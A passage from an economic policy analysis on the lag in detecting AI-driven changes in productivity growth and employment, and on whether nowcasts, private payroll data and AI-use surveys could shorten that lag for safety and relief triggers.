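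The recognition lag matters much more for safety triggers than for relief triggers. A family that has lost its income needs help whether the cause is a recession or a permanent change in the economy, so relief can begin before the cause is clear. A safety trigger has to distinguish a lasting change in growth from an ordinary boom, which is no reason to tighten safeguards on AI.

### Trend and noise

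The usual starting point is to split growth into three parts:

observed growth = trend + cycle + measurement error

Growth combines a lasting trend with a cycle, the temporary effect of booms and recessions. Statistical agencies publish only the total, so economists have to infer the trend.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, use a simple version in which the trend drifts a little each year and everything temporary counts as noise. Under those assumptions, the best way to estimate the trend is a rule called the Kalman filter:

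new estimate = old estimate + λ × (observed growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and λ, the gain, is the fraction of it that the economist treats as lasting. The benchmark gain is 0.115 a year. If the estimated trend is 1.5% and productivity then grows by 3.5%, the surprise is 2 percentage points and the new estimate is 1.5 + 0.115 × 2 = 1.73%.

The gain depends on φ, the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

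λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

Stock and Watson's estimate of 0.03 a quarter compounds to a gain of 1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.115 over a year. This implies a φ of about 0.015, which means that the trend typically moves in a year by only about an eighth as much as the noise does, so the rule ignores most of each surprise.

After a lasting shift in growth, the estimate closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap each year, so after n years it has closed 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of the original gap.

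| Gain per year | Years to absorb half of a shift | Years to absorb 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.078 (low alternative) | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 0.10 (closest match to professional forecasters) | 6.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.115 (benchmark) | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| 0.219 (high alternative) | 2.8 | 6.5 |

These gains are very uncertain. In one of the studies that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90% confidence interval for the gain includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean never learning. The estimates also come from fully revised data. Anyone working with first releases should give each surprise less weight, so the appropriate gain is probably lower and learning slower.

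The benchmark rule is a poor guide to an explosion in growth, because the Kalman filter describes how people learn about shifts of the size they have seen before. If productivity growth jumped from 2% to 12%, the rule would put the trend at only 3.15% a year later. No sensible economist would believe that estimate. Yearly productivity growth has a standard deviation of very roughly 1.5 points, so a 10-point surprise would be more than six standard deviations, too large to put down to noise.

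### The acceleration of the 1990s

The best test case is the last time US productivity growth sped up. In *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms* (2004), Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put growth at about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% a year after that. The table below shows what people thought at the time, using figures collected by Edge and colleagues. The last three columns are estimates of long-run productivity growth by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

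| Early in | Previous year's growth, as known then, % | The same year's growth, as known in 2004, % | CBO, % | CEA, % | Forecasters, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1996 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

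In early 1997, CBO and the forecasters had just lowered their estimates, although growth was already accelerating. The lower estimates were reasonable given the published figures, which showed growth of 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, below the average of the previous twenty years. By 2004, revisions had raised the 1996 figure to 2.5%.

The forecasters' average jumped by 0.7 points in a single year in early 2000, partly because definitions had changed. In late 1999 BEA revised the national accounts, and the changes in method added 0.2 points a year to GDP growth in 1995–98 and 0.4 points in 1987–94. Forecasters surveyed that autumn said the revision had raised their long-run growth estimates by about 0.2 points on average.

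Opinion jumped late because the data were bad, but good data would not have brought a much earlier warning. Edge and colleagues also ran the Kalman filter on the revised figures of 2004, as if they had been available all along. The estimated trend rose by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000, and by 0.9 points between 1995 and 2004. The benchmark rule gives a similar result. Nine years after a lasting rise of 1.5 points in growth, its estimate would have risen by two-thirds of that, or 1.0 point. The three published estimates rose by 0.9 to 1.0 points between 1995 and 2004.

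Academic economists were no quicker. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (Van Norden, 2010) collects what they wrote at the time. In 1998 Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic about computers, wrote that measured productivity growth had failed to accelerate. Kevin Stiroh, with data up to the third quarter of 1998, thought it was too early to tell whether growth had picked up. In 2000 Gordon accepted that productivity had revived but argued that the improvement was largely in computer manufacturing and partly cyclical, a position he gave up only in 2003. In 2004 Ray Fair still argued that 1995 was just a low point in the cycle and that, after allowing for this, later growth looked ordinary.

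Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan recognised much earlier that productivity growth had risen. *Lessons from the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2010) quotes him telling the Fed's rate-setting committee in December 1995 that the gains ought to be visible in the productivity data, but that "the data are lousy". In March 1997 he called the figures very rough estimates, because output and hours come from different sources. The Fed raised interest rates only once in 1996 and 1997, even though unemployment fell below 5%, and inflation stayed low.

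Greenspan was about four years ahead of the forecasters because he disbelieved the official statistics. A trigger fixed in advance can't do that, because it has to use the published number, which was misleading in 1997. Greenspan's success is also only one case. The January 1995 figures showed productivity growing by an average of 2.1% a year in 1992–94, and some people at the time saw an acceleration in them. Two years later, the average for the same years had been revised to 1.3%.

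### The slowdown of the 1970s

Recognition was slow in the other direction too. Productivity growth fell from about 3% a year in the mid-1960s to about 1.5% in the 1970s. The CEA's estimate of the trend for the whole economy came down in steps:

| Year of report | CEA's estimate of trend productivity growth, % |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 2.4 |
| 1977 | 2.1 |
| 1979 | 1.5 |

Almost half of the cut came in 1979, about six years after the date economists now usually give for the start of the slowdown. It was the late 1970s before academic economists began to agree that growth had slowed. Luca Benati, whose work Jacobs and van Norden review, concluded that even the best modern techniques would probably have missed the slowdown in real time.

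Edge and colleagues suggest that households and investors face the same problem as forecasters, because their future wages and returns depend on the trend that forecasters are trying to estimate. In their model, if people recognise a productivity acceleration at once, real interest rates rise, and investment and employment fall sharply. If people learn slowly, there is a long boom and long-term interest rates rise only gradually, which looks much more like the late 1990s.

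### Why waiting helps more than better data

If the delay came mainly from bad first estimates, governments could shorten it by paying for better statistics. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) examines how much of the delay comes from those estimates, using 408 successive editions of the US output-per-hour series, published between 1968 and 2023, and 32 editions of the TFP series, from 1995 to 2022.

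Their model treats each release as true growth plus two kinds of error. "Noise" is ordinary measurement error, unrelated to true growth. "News" is the error that remains after an agency has made the best possible use of incomplete information, so nobody could have predicted the later correction. True growth is the sum of a temporary cycle and a trend that wanders over time. The model can estimate the trend from five releases of each year's figure together and calculate how uncertain the estimate is at each stage.

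The table shows how much each kind of information reduces the uncertainty about a year's trend, starting from before any data for that year exist. Each amount is the difference between two successive totals that Goto and colleagues report.

| Source of information | Labour productivity, % of initial variance | TFP, % of initial variance |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the model's parameters as known | 3.3 | 7.7 |
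| First figure for the year | 15.5 | 5.6 |
| Revisions to that figure | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Figures for later years | 41.0 | 41.9 |
| Still unresolved after 12 years | 26.1 | 36.1 |

Data from later years remove almost three times as much uncertainty as all the revisions do for labour productivity, and nearly five times as much for TFP. These ratios compare variances. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so after 12 years the margin for labour productivity is still about half as wide as it was at the start.

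The exact split depends on the model, so the decimals are not reliable. When the researchers tried different starting assumptions about the size of the errors, the weights on revisions fell from as much as 0.35 to slightly below zero. Changing these assumptions would therefore hardly make revisions more important.

In real time, the model's estimates picked up changes in trend a few years late. The estimated TFP trend also dipped around the recessions of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, though with hindsight it had barely moved. Goto and colleagues add that these dips were within the margin of error, and so should not mislead anyone who takes that margin into account. A trigger with a single threshold would not account for the margin unless its designers had written it into the rule.

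Official estimates of trend growth can change decades later. CBO first put trend TFP growth for 1999 at 1.3%, then raised it to above 2% in 2017 and to between 2.6% and 2.7% in 2021. Its estimate for 2008 fell from 1.2% to below zero. Official estimates of actual TFP growth in 2000 and 2010 changed much less than CBO's trend estimates for those years. Goto and colleagues infer that CBO had mostly changed its view of how far the economy had been from its normal level of activity. Their own model's estimates settle after about five years, and they say it offers little insight into revisions as late as these.

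Faster and more accurate statistics would therefore shorten the recognition lag only somewhat, because most of the lag comes from waiting for later years' data.

### How big does a change have to be?

All these episodes involve shifts of about 1.5 points. Transformative AI might bring a much larger one, and the arithmetic then looks quite different.

Suppose quarterly growth, expressed at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 3 points around its trend. The average of n quarters then has a standard error of 3/√n. A lasting rise of d points stands two standard errors clear of the old trend when d = 2 × 3/√n, or

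n = (6/d)²

At that point the chance of detection is only 50%, because half the time noise pulls the average below the threshold. For a 90% chance, n has to be about (9.8/d)².

| Lasting rise in growth, points | Quarters needed for even odds | Quarters needed for 90% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 97 |
| 2 | 9 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the economist knows the old trend exactly and when it changed. It also assumes that growth jumps in one step, that the noise is normally distributed and independent from quarter to quarter, and that nobody revises the data. Most of these assumptions make detection look easier than it is.

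Van Norden's simulations are some evidence that the formula is about right. He took Canadian output per worker, added artificial breaks in the trend, and counted how often a statistical test designed to detect recent breaks found them. Since the late 1980s the Canadian series has had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the formula becomes (3.4/d)².

| Lasting rise in growth, points | Formula, quarters | Van Norden's simulation, quarters |
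|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 | About 20 |
| 1.4 | 6 | About 6 |
| 2.8 | 1–2 | Fewer than 4 |

US productivity growth has picked up by 0.8 points since late 2019. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives even odds of detecting a rise of that size after about 56 quarters, and only 27 have passed. The rise is now about 1.4 standard errors from zero, or 1.1 after allowing for uncertainty about the old trend. If it continues at exactly this pace, it will become statistically clear in about 2033.

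Growth might instead climb gradually. If it rises by a further percentage point every year, its average excess over the old trend after n quarters is about n/8 points, which passes two standard errors after about 13 quarters. By then growth is already more than 3 points above the old trend. If it rises by 4 points every year, detection takes five or six quarters, and growth is by then more than 5 points above the old trend.

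When growth changes by 10 points, publication lag is the main limit on how quickly the change can be detected, because noise hardly matters for a change that large. The first GDP release after the jump shows only half of it, which is still within two standard errors, so the first clear signal comes with the next release, about seven months after the jump. Detecting a 1-point change takes nine years of data, so a publication lag of a month or two makes no practical difference.

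This is fairly good news for a safety trigger set at a very high growth rate, which would go off months late rather than years late. A trigger set low enough to catch the early stages of an acceleration would either take years to go off or produce false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, checking every quarter whether growth is two standard errors above trend gives about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

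Extreme values are also more common in real data than in a normal distribution. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 10.6% in the second quarter of 2020, because the pandemic put so many low-paid service workers out of work, which raised average output per hour among those who remained. GDP then grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter, as businesses reopened. A safety trigger set at a 10% annual rate of GDP growth in one quarter would have gone off because lockdowns ended. Requiring output to be above its earlier trend as well would have prevented this, since the economy was still smaller than before the pandemic.

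### Methods that may be faster

Some economists are more optimistic about detecting ordinary shifts in growth. They look at many series together, because a change in long-run growth should affect several of them, while much of the noise is specific to each series.

James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model of this kind in which productivity and several related series switch together between a high-growth and a low-growth state. It dates the 1990s acceleration to 1997, and they calculated that it would have detected the change within about six quarters. Van Norden points out that in September 2006 the model gave a probability of well under 10% that the economy had been in the low-growth state in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008 the probability for that quarter had risen to well over 95%, and 15 months later it was below 60%.

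Kahn and Rich's model detects an ordinary acceleration more quickly because it makes strong assumptions. It allows only two growth rates, and any improvement has to be a return to the pattern of the 1960s. The model has no state for growth of 10% or 20%.

Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2017), in *Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth*, use a dynamic factor model, which extracts the common movement from a large set of indicators, and let long-run growth drift instead of assuming two states. They report that, on the data available at the time, the model detects shifts in long-run growth "in a timely and reliable manner". The model places most of the recent US slowdown before the 2008 financial crisis and attributes it to weaker labour productivity. By contrast, they write on the economics site VoxEU, a standard test for breaks would not have found the slowdown of the early 2000s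 until the summer of 2014.

This improves on a delay of almost 15 years, but it is less clear whether it would be enough for a trigger. The model's designers already knew about the slowdown when they built it, so the model may look more timely on that episode than it would on a new one. Van Norden's results on Canadian data are another reason for caution. He tested each quarterly edition of the data from 1990 to 2009, and most of the evidence for a break appeared during recessions and soon vanished. Strong evidence of a change in early 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a single GDP revision removed all of it.

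A safety trigger could use a factor model to start a review, where a mistake does little harm. Letting the model impose restrictions automatically would be risky.

### The Federal Reserve's debate in 2026

The Federal Reserve now faces Greenspan's problem. If AI has raised the trend, the economy can grow faster without causing inflation, and interest rates can be lower. Before Kevin Warsh became chairman in 2026, he argued that AI could be a powerful force for lower inflation (Schmedders, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*, 2026). At his confirmation hearing, he acknowledged that the Fed lacked the data to count on this (MeriTalk). In June he set up five task forces, including one on data sources and one on productivity and jobs (Washington Examiner, *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed*, 2026).

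At the productivity task force's conference in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh said that AI might speed up the generation of ideas, in which case growth could stay well above its long-run average, Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. He did not say that this had begun. The Korea Daily's *AI economic impact* (2026) reports his view that recent productivity growth has been fairly strong, but that a leap large enough to change the long-run trend is not yet confirmed. That fits the Kalman filter, since the benchmark rule, starting from a trend of 1.5% in 2019, would put trend growth at only about 2% now.

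Fed staff have started to model three scenarios:

| Scenario | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and workers share the gains from AI | Above the long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Automation outpaces workers' ability to change jobs | Above the long-run average | Unemployment rises |
| AI investment earns less than investors expect | Slows as share prices and investment fall | Unemployment rises further |

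The scenarios call for different responses, but they could look alike for some time. Heavy investment and high share prices would come before either a lasting boom or a disappointment. Unemployment rises both when automation displaces workers and when the investment boom collapses. A relief trigger could activate in either case before economists agree on the cause.

Warsh's critics disagree with him about the timing of AI's effects, not necessarily about whether it will raise productivity. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls the idea that AI will lower inflation a long-run bet, whereas AI is adding to inflation now. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chairman, said in November that building data centres was pushing up prices. Many of Warsh's colleagues signalled support for higher interest rates. On the other side, the Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just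 challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* warns that if the Fed underestimates what the economy can produce, it could hold back the investment that would raise productivity.

At the San Francisco conference, technology executives described large productivity gains, as Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*. These accounts may well be true, and the Fed may hear them before the effects appear in the statistics. But the executives have a large financial stake in AI, and gains at some companies do not necessarily mean faster growth for the whole economy.

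The Fed can risk acting on a guess because it meets about every six weeks and can change course. Its decisions will also affect the indicators. In mid-November, reporters expected the Fed to raise interest rates by a quarter point at its 8–9 December meeting, which could slow data centre construction by making borrowing more expensive. Monetary policy might then prevent a safety trigger based on computing investment from being activated, even as AI systems kept becoming more capable.

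## Can nowcasts and private data shorten the delay?

Faster data can do little to shorten the recognition lag, but they could give earlier warning of a very large jump in growth or of job losses.

### How a nowcast works

A nowcast estimates GDP growth for a quarter before BEA reports it, using monthly figures such as retail sales, housing starts and factory orders. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes the best-known one, GDPNow. The model splits GDP into 13 components, forecasts each one and adds them up much as BEA does (*GDPNow*, 2026). The bank's economists do not adjust the result using their own judgement.

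A "bridge equation" links each component to the monthly data on it. In its simplest form it is

growth of the component = a + b × growth of the monthly series

The bank estimates a and b from past quarters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and the monthly series grows 4% a year. The component then grows by 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7%, and if it makes up a tenth of GDP, it adds 0.37 points to GDP growth. Another model uses the common movement of many series to forecast the months without data.

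Six or seven times a month, a new release replaces one of these forecasts with a published figure, and the estimate of GDP growth changes. Slides from AUBER (2019), an association of university research centres, show GDPNow's estimate dropping by 0.3 percentage points on the first business day of September 2019 and again in October, each time after a survey of manufacturers reported weak results.

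The New York Fed updates its Staff Nowcast weekly, using a dynamic factor model rather than building GDP up from components. Each data release changes the estimate by the difference between the published figure and the model's forecast of it, multiplied by a weight. The bank also publishes bands that should contain actual growth 50% and 68% of the time (New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics, 2023). A trigger could, for example, require the bottom of the 68% band to be above the threshold.

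### How accurate nowcasts are

For the third quarter of 2026, the Atlanta Fed scheduled its first estimate for 30 July and its last for 28 October, the day before BEA's release. The first estimate therefore came 13 weeks before the release, but almost no data for the quarter existed yet.

Between 2011 and mid-2025, GDPNow's final estimate missed BEA's first estimate by an average of 0.77 percentage points. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 1.17 points. Normally distributed errors with the same average size would have produced about 0.96, so the record must include a few very large misses.

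Earlier estimates can be much further off. For the third quarter of 2021, GDPNow started at about 6% and finished at 0.2%, while BEA's first estimate was 2.0%. But an early estimate can also be more accurate than the consensus forecast. In August 2023, GDPNow put third-quarter growth at about 5% while the Wall Street consensus was 1.8%, Bloomberg reported. BEA's first estimate, in late October, was 4.9%.

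These errors measure the distance from BEA's first estimate, which both banks are trying to predict. The New York Fed stops updating its nowcast for a quarter once that estimate appears, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2019). Fixler and colleagues found that BEA's first estimate differs from its latest one by an average of 1.21 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the final nowcast is typically √(0.77² + 1.21²) ≈ 1.4 points from the latest estimate. That is slightly less accurate than BEA's first estimate, and the nowcast is available only a day or so earlier.

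A nowcast can be closer to the revised growth figure than the official first estimate it is designed to predict. On 25 June 2026, GDPNow put second-quarter growth at 2.5%. BEA's first estimate five weeks later was 1.5%, which it has since raised to 2.2%.

### When past relationships break down

The two models' estimates differed widely in 2020. For the second quarter, GDPNow started at about −12% at the end of April, fell below −50% in early June and finished at about −32%, close to BEA's first estimate of −32.9%. The Staff Nowcast finished at about −14%. For the third-quarter rebound, the Staff Nowcast was about 14% and GDPNow about 37%, compared with BEA's 33.1%.

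GDPNow probably did better because it adds up much of the source data that BEA uses, and those data showed the collapse. The Staff Nowcast depended more on how series had moved together in normal times. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) write in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* that the swings in the data made the model hard to estimate. The New York Fed suspended the nowcast in September 2021 and relaunched it in 2023 with methods that handle volatile data better. A safety trigger for explosive growth should therefore use a nowcast built from the components of GDP.

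Even GDPNow relies on past relationships, because its coefficients are estimated from earlier quarters. In early 2025, importers brought large amounts of gold into the United States ahead of possible tariffs. BEA leaves investment gold out of GDP, but GDPNow's equations treated it like other imports. GDPNow's final estimate of annualized first-quarter growth was −2.7%, while BEA's first estimate was −0.3%.

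AI could cause a similar problem. *The Atlanta Feds GDPNow model during the pandemic* (TABE, 2021), a presentation to Toronto economists, gives investment in intellectual property products, such as software, as an example of a GDP component for which bridge equations work poorly. For such components, the Atlanta Fed averages the bridge equation's forecast with one made from earlier quarterly GDP data, using weights based on past accuracy. A sudden acceleration in software investment might therefore hardly show in GDPNow until BEA published its own figure.

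A nowcast becomes reasonably informative once two months of data are in. For the third quarter of 2026, that was around 17 September, six weeks before BEA's first estimate. Suppose again that growth jumps from 2% to 10% on 1 July. BEA would first report the full 10% at the end of January, seven months later. If the monthly series covered the new output, GDPNow could show that rate by mid-December, and a safety trigger would go off after about five and a half months.

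### Payroll records by age and occupation

BLS already publishes monthly job figures within days, so private payroll records are useful mainly for their extra detail. ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers, records each worker's age and job title, and three Stanford economists have used its data to look for early effects of AI.

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings of whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes, and divides them into five groups. It then compares employment in these groups for workers of different ages.

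Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off.

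No headline series would have revealed this, because the shortfall equals only about 0.9% of all jobs at the firms, spread over three and a half years. Workers aged 22–25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, 57% of the young workers in the study were in the two most exposed groups, and the shortfall in those groups' growth was 21 points (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009).

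The headline figure has also changed with the method. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 13% decline in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% that November. Both figures adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The newer measure does not, and it gives 15% for July 2025, where the old one gave 13%. A relief trigger set at 14% would therefore have gone off under the newer method but not the old one. Private data can be revised just as official statistics can, and ADP has no legal duty to keep supplying them.

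### Did AI cause the gap?

The Stanford economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They test other explanations by comparing workers aged 22–25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, while holding other features of the occupations constant. This table uses firms that they could follow from 2018, and its intervals come from the study's standard errors.

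| Held constant | Difference in employment growth, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates does not change the estimate here, but controlling for education halves it. Generative AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so holding education constant may remove part of AI's own effect. It may also remove the effect of something unrelated to AI that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the payroll data cannot separate the two effects.

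Researchers also disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it does. When the Stanford economists applied a similar method to ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a fall.

Some of the decline began before ChatGPT. Relative employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, but this reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and a correction should have stopped there. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to AI, and did not appear where they mostly work together with it. Education, interest rates and remote work do not obviously predict that pattern.

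A bigger worry is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey. The survey's 95% interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1, so there may have been no gap. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised study, attributes part of the difference to the Census Bureau's recent changes to the survey's population weights and reports that most of the difference is in education, health care and public administration.

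Danish data allow a more direct test, because they show which workplaces use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, and did the same for workplaces. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

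Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the drop. This is fairly strong evidence that something other than employers' use of AI caused the decline. But in the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. They identify adopters from job postings, though, which may miss many firms that use AI.

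The Danish study compares heavier chatbot use with lighter use, which could hide perhaps half of the effect. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work, and active promotion almost doubled this share. Doubling the 2% limit to correct for this still leaves a small number, but the limit applies to average earnings and hours, not to young people's employment. More importantly, the records end in December 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Rival firms might also cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, and a comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss this.

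On this evidence, AI is probably one cause of the US decline, but its share could be anywhere from small to most of it.

### Looking for unemployment instead

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory are economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In March 2026, they scored occupations by how much of the work people already do with Claude, counting full automation twice as heavily as collaboration. They then used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure. Unemployment had not clearly risen more in the exposed group.

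Their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. If the affected group made up a quarter of workers, that rise would add only about 0.25 points to the national unemployment rate, which could pass for ordinary variation. The method would easily detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. They did find that young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant.

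Other work with the same household survey also finds little sign that AI is affecting employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Budget Lab at Yale's 2026 tracking shows little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up that controlled for other differences between occupations found the same. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

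These results do not contradict the ADP study. A fall in hiring among a small group hardly changes total employment, and young people who can't find a job in an exposed occupation may work in another occupation or stay in education. The household survey also has too few young workers in each occupation to measure their employment precisely. The survey is timely enough for a relief trigger, but only a broad shock would be clearly visible in its data.

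### Claims, vacancies and earlier benchmarks

New claims for unemployment benefits are the fastest official sign of layoffs. The US Labor Department publishes them every Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) tracks them alongside job postings on Indeed, ADP's weekly data on employment growth and an unemployment index from the pollster Morning Consult.

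*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts California's unemployment claims by AI exposure and reports the results monthly. September's figures were out by mid-October. The tracker found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but claims rose among exposed workers with college degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area. In September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% on one measure of exposure and 9.1% on another.

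Unemployment insurance claims would miss a hiring freeze like the one in the ADP records, because graduates who have never had a job generally cannot file them. Vacancies should show it sooner. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on white-collar work. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

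The same report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. That number depends heavily on the old trend being the right comparison, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that AI makes job advertisements easier to write, so employers may post jobs that they have less intention of filling. Vacancies could then look healthy while hiring fell.

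Official payroll figures could also be corrected sooner. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compares state payroll estimates with employer tax records every quarter, and the Dallas Fed does the same for Texas. Tax records for April–June 2024, when the large overcount of jobs began, were due around the end of November 2024. An early benchmark against them could have shown the first part of the error about nine months before BLS's preliminary estimate and 14 months before BLS corrected the official series. Quarterly benchmarks also help to date a slowdown, which BLS's yearly benchmark cannot do. But the tax records change after their first release, so an early benchmark is less reliable than the final one.

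### Data on AI use

Unlike these series, the Anthropic Economic Index measures AI use. It matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and records whether users hand over a task or work on it with Claude. Anthropic released editions in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026, so the data can be several months old. The first edition covered only Anthropic's consumer apps, and later ones also covered use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

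The Index covers one company's products, so it can change because customers switch between Claude and other AI models. It also reports shares of use, not amounts. If programming falls from 40% to 30% of conversations while the total doubles, the number of programming conversations rises by 50%. And its fixed list of existing tasks has no place for new kinds of work.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much broader and comes out every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached about a quarter.

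This series also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). It had previously asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Under the old question, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. Under the new one, it soon stood at about 18%. A safety trigger set at 15% would have gone off largely because of the new wording.

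Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The Danish results suggest that managers may not know what their staff use. A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI, since a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated most of its work.

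### How many weeks each source saves

The savings below are approximate and depend on when in the month or quarter a change begins.

| Source | Compared with | Weeks saved | Can it link a change to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPNow, final estimate | BEA's first GDP estimate | Less than 1 | No |
| GDPNow with two months of data | BEA's first GDP estimate | About 6 | No |
| Weekly unemployment claims | Monthly unemployment rate | 2–6 | No, unless sorted by occupation |
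| ADP records by age and occupation | American Community Survey | About 50 | Suggestive evidence only |
| Early payroll benchmarks | BLS's preliminary benchmark | 0–40 | No |
| Census survey and Anthropic Economic Index | No earlier official series | Not applicable | They show AI use, not its effects |

ADP's records shorten the delay so much because the alternative, the American Community Survey, is slow. The Stanford economists published June's results in mid-August, while the survey covers a whole calendar year and comes out the following September.

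A relief trigger could use weekly unemployment claims, but it would need a separate measure of hiring to cover young people. For a safety trigger based on growth, cutting six weeks from a seven-month delay is a modest gain. Data on AI use are more relevant to a safety trigger, but an AI company can develop a dangerous model before any outside business uses it.

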